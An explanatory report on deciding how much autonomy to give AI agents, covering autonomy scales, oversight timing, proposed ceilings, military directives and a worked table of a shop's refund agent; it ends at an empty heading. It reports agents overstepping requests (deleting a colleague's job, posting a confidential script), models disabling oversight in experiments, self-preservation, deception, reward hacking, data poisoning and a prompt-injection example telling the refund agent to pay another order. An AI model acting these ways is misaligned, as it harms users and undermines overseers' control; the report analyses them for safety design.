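# How much autonomy to give AI agents

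## What autonomy means for an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions in pursuit of a goal. A tool is any software the system can operate, such as a web browser, a command line, an email account or a payment service. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots like ChatGPT, but their tools distinguish them from chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad advice about a database, nothing breaks unless someone follows it, whereas an agent with access to the database can break it directly.

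Researchers and companies do not agree on what an AI agent is. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two of the best-known definitions. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. The word "independently" makes it harder to discuss how much independence to allow, because a system that stopped for permission at every step would hardly count as an agent. It is clearer to define agents by their tools and goals, and to treat independence as a separate quantity that people can increase or decrease.

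### The working loop

An agent works in a cycle, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) breaks into three steps: gather context, take an action, and observe the outcome. Ordinary software called a harness runs the tool that the model has chosen, returns the result to the model, and starts the next round.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at the oil company ExxonMobil. The system looks after a platform that holds data from drilling sensors. A user gives it the goal of finding and fixing gaps in the data, and it plans by splitting that goal into detection, diagnosis and repair. It calls a tool that compares the stored data with what should be there and identifies the gaps. It then searches the job logs for the cause and runs a job to fill in the missing data. Each result shapes the next step, so the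 user cannot know at the outset exactly which actions the system will take.

In every round, the harness could stop before executing the chosen action and wait for a person. Most arguments about autonomy are about how often it should stop and for which actions.

### Autonomy and capability

Autonomy is the extent to which an agent acts without a person's involvement, within the limits set by the people who build, deploy and use it. This report does not use the word in the moral philosopher's sense of self-government. Autonomy is also distinct from capability, which is what an agent is able to do, whether or not anyone permits it.

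Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can decide on autonomy separately from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only call a calculator has a great deal of autonomy if it does sums all day without supervision. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) likewise distinguishes an agent's tools, which determine what actions it can take, from its configuration, which determines how autonomously it takes them.

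Some definitions of autonomy don't separate what an agent can do from what it is permitted to do. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy level as the highest task complexity at which its success rate still clears a chosen threshold. This is a useful measure of capability, but it means a better model makes an agent more autonomous even if nobody has permitted it to do more. The definition therefore doesn't address how much autonomy to permit.

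ExxonMobil's procedure grades each system twice. Reviewers first rate what the system can do on a five-step scale, which sets the highest level of autonomy they may permit. They then lower that level, if necessary, until they find the risk acceptable. If the risk is too high even at the lowest level, where the agent runs only single tasks on command, the developers must redesign the system before deployment. Zheng and colleagues compare this with employment, where someone fully able to do a job may still need approval to act.

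The data-repair system was judged capable of running whole workflows unsupervised. The company still has a supervisor approve its consequential actions, because a bad repair can corrupt every system that draws on the same data. A second system helps engineers with about 20,000 field reports a year. It can carry out multi-step tasks under supervision, but the company only lets it advise, because nobody can take back wrongly sized equipment once it is down a well. Both systems operate one autonomy level below the highest they are capable of. Zheng and colleagues do not present this as a rule, and two cases at one company could not establish one. The cases do show that an organisation can deliberately give an agent less autonomy than it is capable of and explain why.

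### Five levels, by the user's role

Engineers were grading the independence of machines long before language models existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied how people remotely control underwater vehicles and introduced a ten-level scale from human control to computer automation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) places that scale at the start of a tradition that also includes the car industry's levels of driving automation. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues.

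Those five levels are defined by the user's role. Feng and colleagues take a single agent through all of them to show that the role can change while everything else stays the same. The agent can operate a computer through its screen, browse the web, run code and write documents, and it shares the user's machine. At every level, the user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

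At level 1 the user is an **operator**. The user plans the work, opens the browser, decides to read existing reports before looking for data, and asks the agent for a summary or a search term. When the user moves to a code editor to chart a dataset, the agent offers completions. The agent may suggest an action without being asked, but it carries it out only if the user agrees.

A **collaborator**, at level 2, shares the work. The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The agent then reads and summarises reports while the user handles the hypotheses and data analysis. When the agent hits a paywall, it tells the user, who lets it skip the article. Both write in a shared document, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time, for instance if it starts listing references that do not exist.

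At level 3 the agent leads and the user becomes a **consultant**. For example, the agent proposes a plan that includes data analysis, but the user wants to see the research questions first, so the agent drops the analysis. Later it asks the user which areas of the literature to examine more closely and whether its references are suitable. The user can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may have no way to take over the work directly.

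The level 4 user is an **approver**. The agent shows its plan without inviting comments, chooses its own sources and datasets, and turns to the user only when it cannot continue alone or when an action needs approval. In the example, it asks for login details and the key to an analysis tool. It also asks the user to confirm the report's format, and this request shows the difference between the levels most clearly. A level 3 agent would ask what the user wants the report to look like, whereas the level 4 agent has already chosen a casual document in bullet points and asks the user only to approve or reject it.

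At level 5 the user is an **observer**. The agent plans, reads, downloads data, writes the analysis code, works around obstacles on its own and delivers a finished report. The user can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the "user" can be another AI agent, so an agent that constantly consults its user, and therefore ranks low, may have no human involved. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adapts the levels for regulated settings such as public administration. In its version, the person at level 5 monitors the agent and can intervene, while in the original that person can only shut it down. Two suppliers could therefore both report "level 5" and mean different things.

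### A scale by control of the program

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades a system by how much of the program's flow the model controls, rather than by the user's role. "Flow" means which instructions run, in what order and for how long. The paper opposes developing systems at the top grade, full autonomy.

| Grade | What the model controls | What people control |
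| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple processor | Nothing in the flow; the program just uses the model's output | The whole flow |
| Router | Which ready-made path the program takes | How each path works |
| Tool call | Which tool runs, and with what inputs | What the available functions do |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when, how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | The code itself, which the model writes and runs | Nothing |

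Mitchell and colleagues treat a rise on this scale as a decrease in both the input a user provides and the code a developer writes. The two often decrease together, but one can decrease without the other.

Suppose a program reads a company's incoming email at night, and a model sends each message down one of two fixed paths, "forward to billing" or "forward to support". Mitchell and colleagues would call this a router, one step from the bottom of their scale. By the user's role, however, it belongs at or near level 5, because no user takes part while it runs. A programming assistant might instead write new code for whatever the user asks and run it only after the user has read it and pressed a button. The model creates the code that the machine executes, which is what defines the top grade in the table. By the user's role, the assistant is at level 1, because it executes nothing without the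 user's agreement. Mitchell and colleagues might fairly answer that the button keeps a human in control and so disqualifies the assistant from the top grade, but that answer brings the user's role back into a scale that was supposed to depend on program flow.

The scale based on control of program flow indicates how hard it will be to predict what a system might try, while the scale based on the user's role indicates whether anyone will have a chance to object. Someone deciding how far an agent may act needs both, but the user's role, which Feng and colleagues measure, is closer to what that person can grant or withhold.

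### Before, during and after the action

Oversight is any arrangement that lets people, or systems acting for them, watch, stop or correct an agent. How much it can achieve depends heavily on when it happens. Suppose the repair job at ExxonMobil is a mistake. A supervisor who has to approve the job beforehand can prevent it. A supervisor who monitors the job while it runs can interrupt it if they notice in time, though some bad data may already have reached other systems. Someone who reviews the log the next morning can only repair what is repairable and change the settings for the next run.

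Products on the market mix these. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, using public information and correspondence with developers. Agents that run from a command line asked for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files or executing commands. Several browser agents asked only at high-risk steps, such as logging in or paying. Five of the 30 offered a form of "watch mode", which lets the user follow critical actions live, and ten provided detailed records of what the agent had done. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Staufer and colleagues found no documented stop control for four others that could run by themselves, and on some business platforms the only option was to stop every agent at once. These counts reflect what companies had published, so undocumented controls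 may exist, though they are of limited use to customers who don't know about them.

Up to level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, a person can be asked to approve consequential actions before the agent takes them. At level 5, a person can only monitor the agent and review its actions, and the only way to intervene during a run is to switch the agent off.

### Who sets the level

The developer decides which settings exist and which one is the default. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that in August 2026 the company switched the default on several of its subscription plans to an "auto mode", which replaces this manual review and lets the agent work for longer stretches.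 Users can still choose a different default, but many people never change a default, and for them the developer's decision alone changed the agent's autonomy.

An organisation that deploys an agent chooses its tools and data and can require approval for particular actions, as ExxonMobil did. Its control is limited because it usually did not build the model. Staufer and colleagues give the example of HubSpot, whose Breeze platform lets businesses assemble their own agents from templates. Actions require approval by default, but a business can configure an agent to start automatically, for example when a record changes, and act in the background without approval. HubSpot cannot foresee every use its customers will find, and the customers cannot inspect the model, so neither has a full view of the agent they have jointly produced.

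Users adjust an agent's autonomy within the range available to them. In Claude Code, they could always allow more autonomy than the original default, up to a setting with "dangerously" in its name that turns off every permission prompt. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users tend to let the agent run for longer.

Regulators can prohibit some of the settings that others might choose for an agent. Safin and Balta point out that law can cap an agent's autonomy by reserving certain decisions for humans, and can also restrict the data and systems the agent may reach. They cite the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight for uses it classes as high-risk, and the EU's data protection law.

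Feng and colleagues would add an outside certifier. A government agency, non-profit or company would issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would give the certifier a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The certifier would run private tests before issuing the certificate. A new tool or environment would invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it.

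The "assisted evaluation" that Feng and colleagues sketch is the weak point of their proposal, because it measures an agent's capability rather than its autonomy. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches the required success rate, it counts as level 5. If it fails, a standby user gives it more help in each successive round, and the amount of help it needed determines its level. This finds the least user involvement with which the agent can succeed. A highly capable agent designed to ask before every purchase could pass the first round on tasks that involve no purchases and be rated level 5. To support a certificate of "no higher than level 3", a tester would have to look for occasions when the agent should have consulted someone but went ahead anyway. The proposal does not describe such a test.

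### What a single number hides

A certificate would also name one maximum level for a whole agent, but few agents operate at only one level. Staufer and colleagues gave most of the agents they rated a range. In ChatGPT Agent, the same window can produce a plain answer at level 1 or a series of actions on websites at level 4. Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not anticipate which requests will have real consequences.

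Levels of autonomy also vary within a single task. An assistant that tidies a shared folder might read any file without asking, rename files while the owner watches, ask before moving anything out of the folder, and have no access to the delete command. Calling this assistant "level 4" would be defensible but nearly useless, because the owner could not tell from the label whether deletion needs approval or is impossible, which is probably the first thing the owner wants to know. Safin and Balta's account of checkpoints, which are fixed pauses at chosen steps of a workflow, fits this example. A checkpoint moves the agent towards level 4 at that step without changing its level at the other steps.

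The number also doesn't measure stakes. Safin and Balta describe one agent that scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings to an internal dashboard, and another that completes an entire procurement filing, writing to official records as it goes. In both cases, a person only monitors the agent. The scanning agent has read-only access to outside sources and cannot alter any official record, so the worst it can do is post a bad briefing. Undoing a mistaken filing may take a formal cancellation or an appeal. Safin and Balta therefore grade what an agent can perceive and affect on a second axis, which they call agency. They treat reversibility as a property of the action itself, so a manager's approval doesn't make a payment easier to recover.

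Automation researchers had already run into this difficulty with Sheridan and Verplank's single scale. Later work divided automation into four types and allowed one machine to have a different level of each. Shneiderman (2020) objected to the single scale because it implies that more automation must mean less human control. He proposed two separate dimensions so that designers could aim for a high level of both. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) goes further and describes an agent by a profile of seven capacities, only one of which is autonomy.

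Most people don't need a profile of seven capacities for practical decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the simpler approach of choosing autonomy separately for each class of task. For the folder assistant, the owner would decide separately how much autonomy to allow for reading, renaming and moving files. Deletion needs no level because the owner has withheld the delete command.

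## Whether any level of autonomy should be ruled out

Anyone who sets autonomy separately for each class of task first has to decide whether to rule out some levels for every task. One option is to fix a ceiling in advance that no agent may pass, however well it performs. The other is to decide case by case, so that even the highest level is open to an agent with a good enough record. A ceiling is easy to state and hard for someone with a deadline to argue away, but it will sometimes forbid a level of autonomy at which an agent would have done more good than harm.

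### The argument from ceding control

Mitchell and colleagues, researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, argue for a ceiling just below full autonomy. Their argument has four premises:

1. Autonomy comes in degrees, and each step up transfers some control from people to the system.
2. Risks to people rise as they cede control.
3. The gravest risks concern safety, because they include loss of life and because one safety failure can lead to others. An outsider who hijacks an agent, for example, can use the data it leaks to damage the user's reputation or finances.
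4. Full autonomy has no clear benefit to set against these risks, while partly autonomous agents offer a better balance.

They conclude that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. To support it, Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news articles, sorted them under 14 values such as privacy and accuracy, and reasoned about how increasing autonomy would affect each value. For example, an inaccurate model that can only call tools might pick the wrong one. If it also controls a sequence of steps, its errors compound, and with full autonomy the result may bear no relation to what anyone wanted. This reasoning is plausible, but the paper does not compare how often agents at different levels of autonomy cause harm.

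A steady rise in risk would justify more caution at every grade, but would not justify a ban at any particular one. The case for banning only the highest grade depends on something changing there, and Mitchell and colleagues identify such a change in their discussion of security. At the four lower grades, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with third parties. An agent at the highest grade writes and runs new code, so it can open a breach that its developers did not foresee.

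Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computer systems showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the warning systems and found the error. The example strongly supports keeping people in the decision to launch nuclear weapons, but it is much weaker evidence that an agent repairing databases needs the same oversight.

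### What the definition forbids

Mitchell and colleagues define fully autonomous agents as systems "capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". Which agents their limit rules out depends on the phrase "beyond predefined constraints", which the highest level of their scale omits. Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025), an earlier version of the argument, suggests reading the phrase strictly. It describes the constraints as a set of code options that the developer controls, and warns that an agent free to write other code could "override all human control".

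On that reading, the ceiling forbids ordinary programming agents. Claude Code and its competitors write and run new programs every day that no developer has listed in advance. The warning is also too broad, because what a program can do depends on where it runs. In a sandbox (an isolated environment) with no network connection or stored passwords, bad code can do little beyond ruining the files inside, unless it escapes.

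On a looser reading, the sandbox itself counts as a predefined constraint, as do blocked network addresses or a spending cap. Programming agents that work within such limits are then acceptable, and the ceiling forbids only agents whose code can get around them. This version is much easier to defend, but it makes compliance depend on the quality of the sandbox. Because the definition covers what a system is "capable of", an agent that could break out already exceeds the ceiling, even if it has never tried and nobody meant to give it that freedom. A developer who accepts this ceiling therefore has to test the limits as well as specify them.

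### Agents that set their own objectives

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) sets a different limit. It uses three levels of autonomy from the engineer Bernard Zeigler: a system achieves objectives that people set, adapts to changes in its environment, or develops its own objectives. The paper defines full autonomy as the third level without "responsible human oversight". A programming agent that fixes the bug it was asked to fix falls well below this limit, whatever code it writes. An agent that decided for itself, without such oversight, what a company's investments should achieve would exceed it, even if it could only call ten functions that a developer had written.

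Of the twelve arguments Adewumi and colleagues make, the most serious concern goals and control. A system that replaced its assigned goal with one harmful to humanity could become an existential threat if nobody could correct it. They cite experiments by Meinke and colleagues (2024) in which leading models tried to disable oversight controls after researchers had strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. They add that a model's written reasoning may omit what actually drove its answer, so a person reading it could miss the problem. Attackers could also tamper with training data. In some studies, fewer than 50 corrupted training examples were enough to plant a targeted fault in a neural network that otherwise worked normally.

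Other arguments on the list are weaker reasons to cap autonomy. The OECD's count of reported AI incidents rose from under 100 to over 600 after early 2023, but AI use and press attention also grew in that period, and the count does not separate incidents by level of autonomy. Agents at any level can cause job losses.

Adewumi and colleagues also answer six objections. One is that developers should build AI that is friendly to people. They reply that developers already try, and that the usual training methods have side effects such as flattery and exploiting flaws in the reward. Another is that companies test their models extensively before release. They reply that testing does not guarantee safety. That is true, but human oversight does not guarantee it either. Some philosophers argue that an AI system could never be fully autonomous because it would have no rational basis for changing its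 final goal. Adewumi and colleagues answer that the ability to reconsider one's goals is a hallmark of intelligence, and again cite the experiments by Meinke and colleagues.

Those experiments do not fit the argument well. Adewumi and colleagues describe models that evaded oversight while pursuing a goal people had pushed them to pursue, which is possible at the first of Zeigler's levels. Adewumi and colleagues also write that autonomous weapons at the second level would be enough for an existential threat if nobody oversaw them. Both points suggest that the lack of oversight matters more than whether the agent chose its own objective. They reject any expiry date for their ceiling on autonomy, but they leave developers and other stakeholders to decide what responsible oversight means in each use case, so in practice most of the decision would still be made case by case.

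### Capable AI that does not act

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes building AI that is highly capable but not an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues divide agency into three parts, which are intelligence, goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others), and the range of actions open to a system. They claim that a system needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most of the danger. Their "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and its only kind of action would be to state how probable an answer is.

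The design has two parts. One generates possible explanations of the data and weights them by how well they fit and how simple they are. The other averages over those explanations to answer a question. If two explanations are equally good and only one implies that an action will cause harm, the system should report a probability of harm of about one half. A conventionally trained model might give only the harmless explanation and sound confident.

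Such a system could help scientists and also check agents. *AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later*, the longer version of *AI Safety* (2026), gives the example of an agent that proposes to deploy a software patch.

The predictor would estimate the likely consequences, and the surrounding software would block the patch if the probability of harm exceeded a threshold that people had set.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a formal argument that the predictor itself would be safe. Training would never reward it for what happens in the world after it gives an answer, so it would have no incentive to steer events. They then prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor anyway:

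P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, before training favours some over others. C is the most that training could multiply that share by accident. For illustration, if R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be small, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and nothing in training rewards that coordination, but they have not measured either for a working system.

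The proof also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of any agent built around the predictor. The last exclusion matters most here because, as the 2025 paper acknowledges, a user could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answer and feeding back the result. Someone would then have to decide how much autonomy to give that agent. The proposal could still reduce what people give up under a ceiling on autonomy, since they would not need an agent for work that consists of answering questions. It offers less for work that requires action, such as repairing a company's data overnight.

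### Whether risk always rises with autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues' ratings are less uniform than their main claim. They rate risk as rising with autonomy for nine of the 14 values, including safety, security and privacy. For the other five (assistance, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability), they find that more autonomy brings both risks and benefits.

The claim that risk rises as human involvement shrinks does not hold when the agents compared have different powers. Safin and Balta's read-only legislation scanner, which needs no approvals, is less dangerous than an agent that moves a company's money with a manager approving every transfer. The claim has to be limited to cases where the model, the task and the agent's access stay the same and only the human involvement changes.

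Even then there are exceptions, such as the bomb-defusing robots that Mitchell and colleagues mention. If the radio link fails halfway through, a robot that can finish the job alone may be safer than one that waits for instructions. Removing a person raises risk only if that person was preventing more harm than their mistakes and delays caused. That is probably true of most consequential tasks today, but it has to be checked for each task.

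### What a ceiling would cost

Critics of a limit on autonomy can point out that people who answer many approval prompts tend to pay less attention to each. Weak review may still be worth having, depending on the stakes. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions a year, ten of them harmful, and a tired reviewer stops three. At a minute each, the reviews take about 167 hours. If a harmful action costs £500 to fix, the company has used about a month of someone's time to save £1,500. If a harmful action could destroy the company, stopping three is worth far more than a month's work, but seven still get through, so review is the wrong safeguard and the company should not have given the agent that power at all.

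Some tasks, such as stopping a cyberattack in progress, leave no time to consult anyone. People can still decide beforehand what the agent may do and under what conditions, and keep the means to switch it off. Neither Adewumi and colleagues' ceiling nor the looser reading of Mitchell and colleagues' would forbid this, because people have set the objective and the limits. The difficult cases are unforeseen situations that need an immediate response nobody can undo. The 1980 false alarm was close to such a case, and people found the error because they paused to check.

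Delay also does harm when there is time to ask a person, and people make mistakes too. Adewumi and colleagues answer the objection that human involvement is a bottleneck by arguing that removing people would make them redundant and lower their sense of their own worth. This doesn't help someone who is harmed by the delay. A better reply is that ruling out only the highest level of autonomy leaves most tasks unaffected, so an organisation can still weigh delay against error in each of them.

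The benefits lost by setting a ceiling on autonomy depend on how broadly its supporters define full autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues discuss the hope that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level ability across most tasks, could help with problems such as climate change and hunger, but they answer that people should still keep some control over it. Under the looser reading of their definition, a ceiling gives up little, because few users want an agent with no limits at all. The strict reading offers wider protection but would rule out programming agents, so supporters cannot claim that protection while also saying that little is lost.

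### Irreversible harm and competition

Deciding case by case works well when people can learn from mistakes. If an agent misfiles some documents, for example, its owner can notice and tighten the limits. But after a sufficiently bad irreversible action, nobody would be able to make that correction. Bengio and colleagues therefore appeal to the precautionary principle, which calls for restraint when a harm would be extreme and its likelihood is unknown. They point out that scientists have applied it to geoengineering and to research that makes pathogens more dangerous.

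That principle could, if used carelessly, forbid anything for which someone can imagine a disaster. But Bengio and colleagues support their concern by arguing that self-preservation is useful for almost any goal an agent might have, and by citing experiments in which models deceived people. They also cite a survey in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligent AI above 10 per cent. Expert opinion is a poor measure of the true probability, but it is a good reason not to treat it as negligible. These arguments concern highly capable, general agents with wide access. Bengio and colleagues accept that narrow agents, such as those that drive cars, might operate safely if their abilities are limited enough.

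Competition is another reason for a fixed ceiling on autonomy. A team that keeps an approval step may release its product later than a rival that drops it, so the team is tempted to drop the step at every release. Bengio and colleagues argue that rivalry between companies and between countries favours ever more autonomous systems. A ceiling takes the decision away from people who stand to gain from allowing more autonomy. But competition also discourages companies and countries from adopting a ceiling alone, because they would bear all of the disadvantage. Bengio and colleagues therefore see global coordination as the only solution.

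### Military force

Governments have debated limits on autonomy in weapons for more than a decade. Adewumi and colleagues cite an open letter, signed by more than 4,900 AI and robotics researchers, that called for a ban on autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They also cite Riesen (2022), who made a moral case for fully autonomous weapons that reliably obey the laws of war, but they object that he did not explain how to verify that reliability.

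The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing. According to *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, people must also be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways. Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) reports that those who authorise or operate the weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

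The directive requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. It exempts some systems, including supervised ones that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. This exemption applies the "no time to consult" argument, with people setting the conditions in advance.

None of this sets a maximum level of autonomy. The Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". It also does not require a person to approve each strike. "Appropriate levels" of judgment can mean a decision about each target, or a single decision to activate a weapon in a certain area for a certain time. A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalled in War on the Rocks that many people inside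 the Pentagon had wrongly believed it banned autonomous weapons.

The 2023 requirements may also change quickly, so anyone relying on them should check for a later version. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask what would offset the risks if a revision sped up deployment, compressed testing or curtailed human judgment over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). There is pressure to move fast. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon wants a new command for drones and robotic systems to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

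An international limit on autonomy would first need an agreed definition, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have none for lethal autonomous weapons. Without one, two governments could accept the same limit and apply it to different weapons. Some organisations are nonetheless calling, on ethical grounds, for these weapons to be regulated internationally or banned.

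### What each side would have to show

Supporters of a ceiling need a definition that two inspectors could apply to the same real agent and reach the same answer. They also need to identify a harm that the ceiling would prevent but narrower limits, such as a good sandbox or a withheld payment tool, would not. Both are fairly easy for a ceiling on nuclear launch decisions. Mitchell and colleagues have done neither convincingly for a ceiling on agents that write their own code, because a strict reading of their definition covers too much and a looser one relies on the narrower limits to prevent harm. If rivals remain free to ignore the ceiling, its supporters must also show that it is worth adopting alone.

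Those who favour deciding case by case have to show that they can recognise an unfit agent before it does something irreversible. Success on tasks where errors do little harm is only indirect evidence of that. They also have to show that the people deciding will sometimes refuse, even when refusing means losing money or a military advantage. ExxonMobil did refuse when it kept its field-report system in an advisory role, but the company itself would have borne the losses from a mistake. There is less reason to be confident that decision-makers will refuse when they stand to gain and the losses fall on everyone else.

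## Listing what the agent can do and limiting its access

Deciding case by case starts with a list of what the agent could do, which is usually more than its job title suggests. An agent that handles refunds, for example, reads private orders, writes to customers and moves money. It helps to break the job down into single actions, where an action is one use of one tool, so that a person can allow some actions and not others.

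### Rating each action

For each action, the person deciding asks how badly a mistake could hurt someone, whether anyone could undo it and what that would take, how many people it would affect, and whether the user authorised the action.

Safin and Balta's scale of agency is a rough way to start sorting what an agent can do. At level 1, the agent only reasons about text it is given. At level 2, it can use safe local tools, such as a checker that flags missing fields in a form. At level 3, it can read outside sources but change nothing. Level 4 adds changes that are easy to undo, such as a pending note that a caseworker can correct before submitting it. Level 5 adds payments, final submissions and other changes that are hard to undo. Documentation from xAI, the developer of the Grok models, is useful for checking that the list of what the agent can do is complete. It advises users to set explicit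 boundaries for sending messages, publishing, spending or transferring money, deleting or overwriting data, changing permissions, changing live systems and accepting legal terms.

A low-severity mistake can do serious harm if it affects many people. An agent that mistakenly promises one customer a $5 voucher does little harm, but if it promises the voucher to 40,000 customers, the shop has to pay $200,000 or break its promise to all of them. Averaging the ratings would hide this. It makes more sense to multiply the harm per person by the number of people, then estimate how much of the total the shop could recover.

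Authorisation is harder to rate because people give vague instructions. Anthropic instructs the automated reviewer in Claude Code to treat everything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and to count "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order. In one incident at the company, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the shared computers, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had authorised a cancellation, but not of that job, which might have belonged to a colleague. So a rating has to cover the target of an action as well as its type.

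Listing what an agent can do and limiting its access doesn't measure how likely it is to make a mistake. In *How much can you delegate to agents?*, a guide from the software company PostHog, Yoon (2026) argues that the right amount of delegation depends entirely on the task, not the model. Yoon asks whether the agent's work is easy to check and whether a mistake is easy to undo. This argument is half right. A better model doesn't make a wrong payment easier to recover, but it may make fewer wrong payments, which also matters once the worst case is bearable.

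### A shop's refund agent

Suppose an online shop with 40,000 customers has an agent that answers refund requests by email. It can read orders, email customers, pay refunds of up to $1,000 and close accounts. Companies already sell agents for this kind of work. In July, for example, OpenAI (2026) introduced Presence, a product for agents that answer questions, use company systems, take approved actions and escalate.

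The customer who writes in is not in charge of this agent. A customer can authorise closing their own account, but only the shop can authorise a refund, which it does through its refund policy.

| Action | Severity | Can the shop undo it? | People affected | Authorised? | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the orders of the customer who wrote in | Low | Nothing to undo | One | Yes | Read-only access to that customer's orders |
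| Read other customers' orders | High | Not once the data has left the shop | Up to 40,000 | No | The agent's login does not cover them |
| Reply to the customer who wrote in | Low to medium | No, but it can send a correction | One | Yes, about the request | Replies go only to the address on the order |
| Email anyone else | Medium to high | No | Up to 40,000 | No | The agent has no tool for it |
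| Refund up to $1,000 to the original card | Medium | Only if the customer pays it back | One, and the shop | Yes, if the policy allows it | $1,000 per order and $5,000 per day; money leaves the next morning |
| Refund more, or to a different card | High | Rarely | One, and the shop | No | The payment system rejects it |
| Close an account at its owner's request | Medium | Yes, for 30 days | One | Yes | The owner confirms through a link; the shop keeps the data for 30 days |
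| Close any other account | High | Yes, for 30 days | One | No | Impossible without the owner's confirmation |

Refunds and emails each have two rows because the rating depends on the details. The agent would use the same tool to send $40 to the original card or $4,000 to a stranger's, so "can pay refunds" is too broad an entry to set a limit on.

A list of single actions can also miss harm that comes from combining them. Reading orders changes nothing and sending one email is a small matter, but an agent that can read every order and email any address can leak the whole customer database, so the shop limits both. A cap of $1,000 per payment would let the agent refund a $3,000 order in three payments, so the cap in the table applies to the whole order.

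### Four causes of harmful action

Anthropic distinguishes four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous, and a limit that works well against one may do little against another.

An agent may exceed the request while trying to help. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an agent was about to post a script on an outside website for debugging, although the user might have considered it confidential. The refund agent would make this kind of mistake if it paid an unrequested refund to a customer who had only complained about a late parcel. Anthropic finds such behaviour hard to catch because it looks like reasonable problem-solving that goes further than the user intended.

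An agent may also misjudge an action's effects, for instance by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. The refund agent might try to close an account that looks like a duplicate but belongs to the customer's husband.

Outsiders can plant instructions in material that the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. The refund agent is especially exposed because its job is to read messages from strangers. A stranger could include a line telling the agent to refund somebody else's order.

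Lastly, an agent may pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, though it tests every model for it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), however, warns that deception, unauthorised access and reward hacking will create increasingly serious risk as models improve. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in training without achieving what the developers intended. For example, if developers had rewarded the refund agent for having few open complaints, it might learn to get rid of complaints without solving the customers' problems.

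A wrong refund looks the same in the shop's accounts whatever caused it, so the shop has good reason to enforce limits in ordinary software outside the agent, such as a payment system that rejects anything above $1,000. Writing "never refund more than $1,000" in the agent's instructions would probably be enough if the agent is trying to do what the shop wants and only needs to know the policy. The instruction is much less reliable when an attacker has supplied competing ones, and less reliable still if the agent is pursuing a different goal.

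### What the limits do and what they cost

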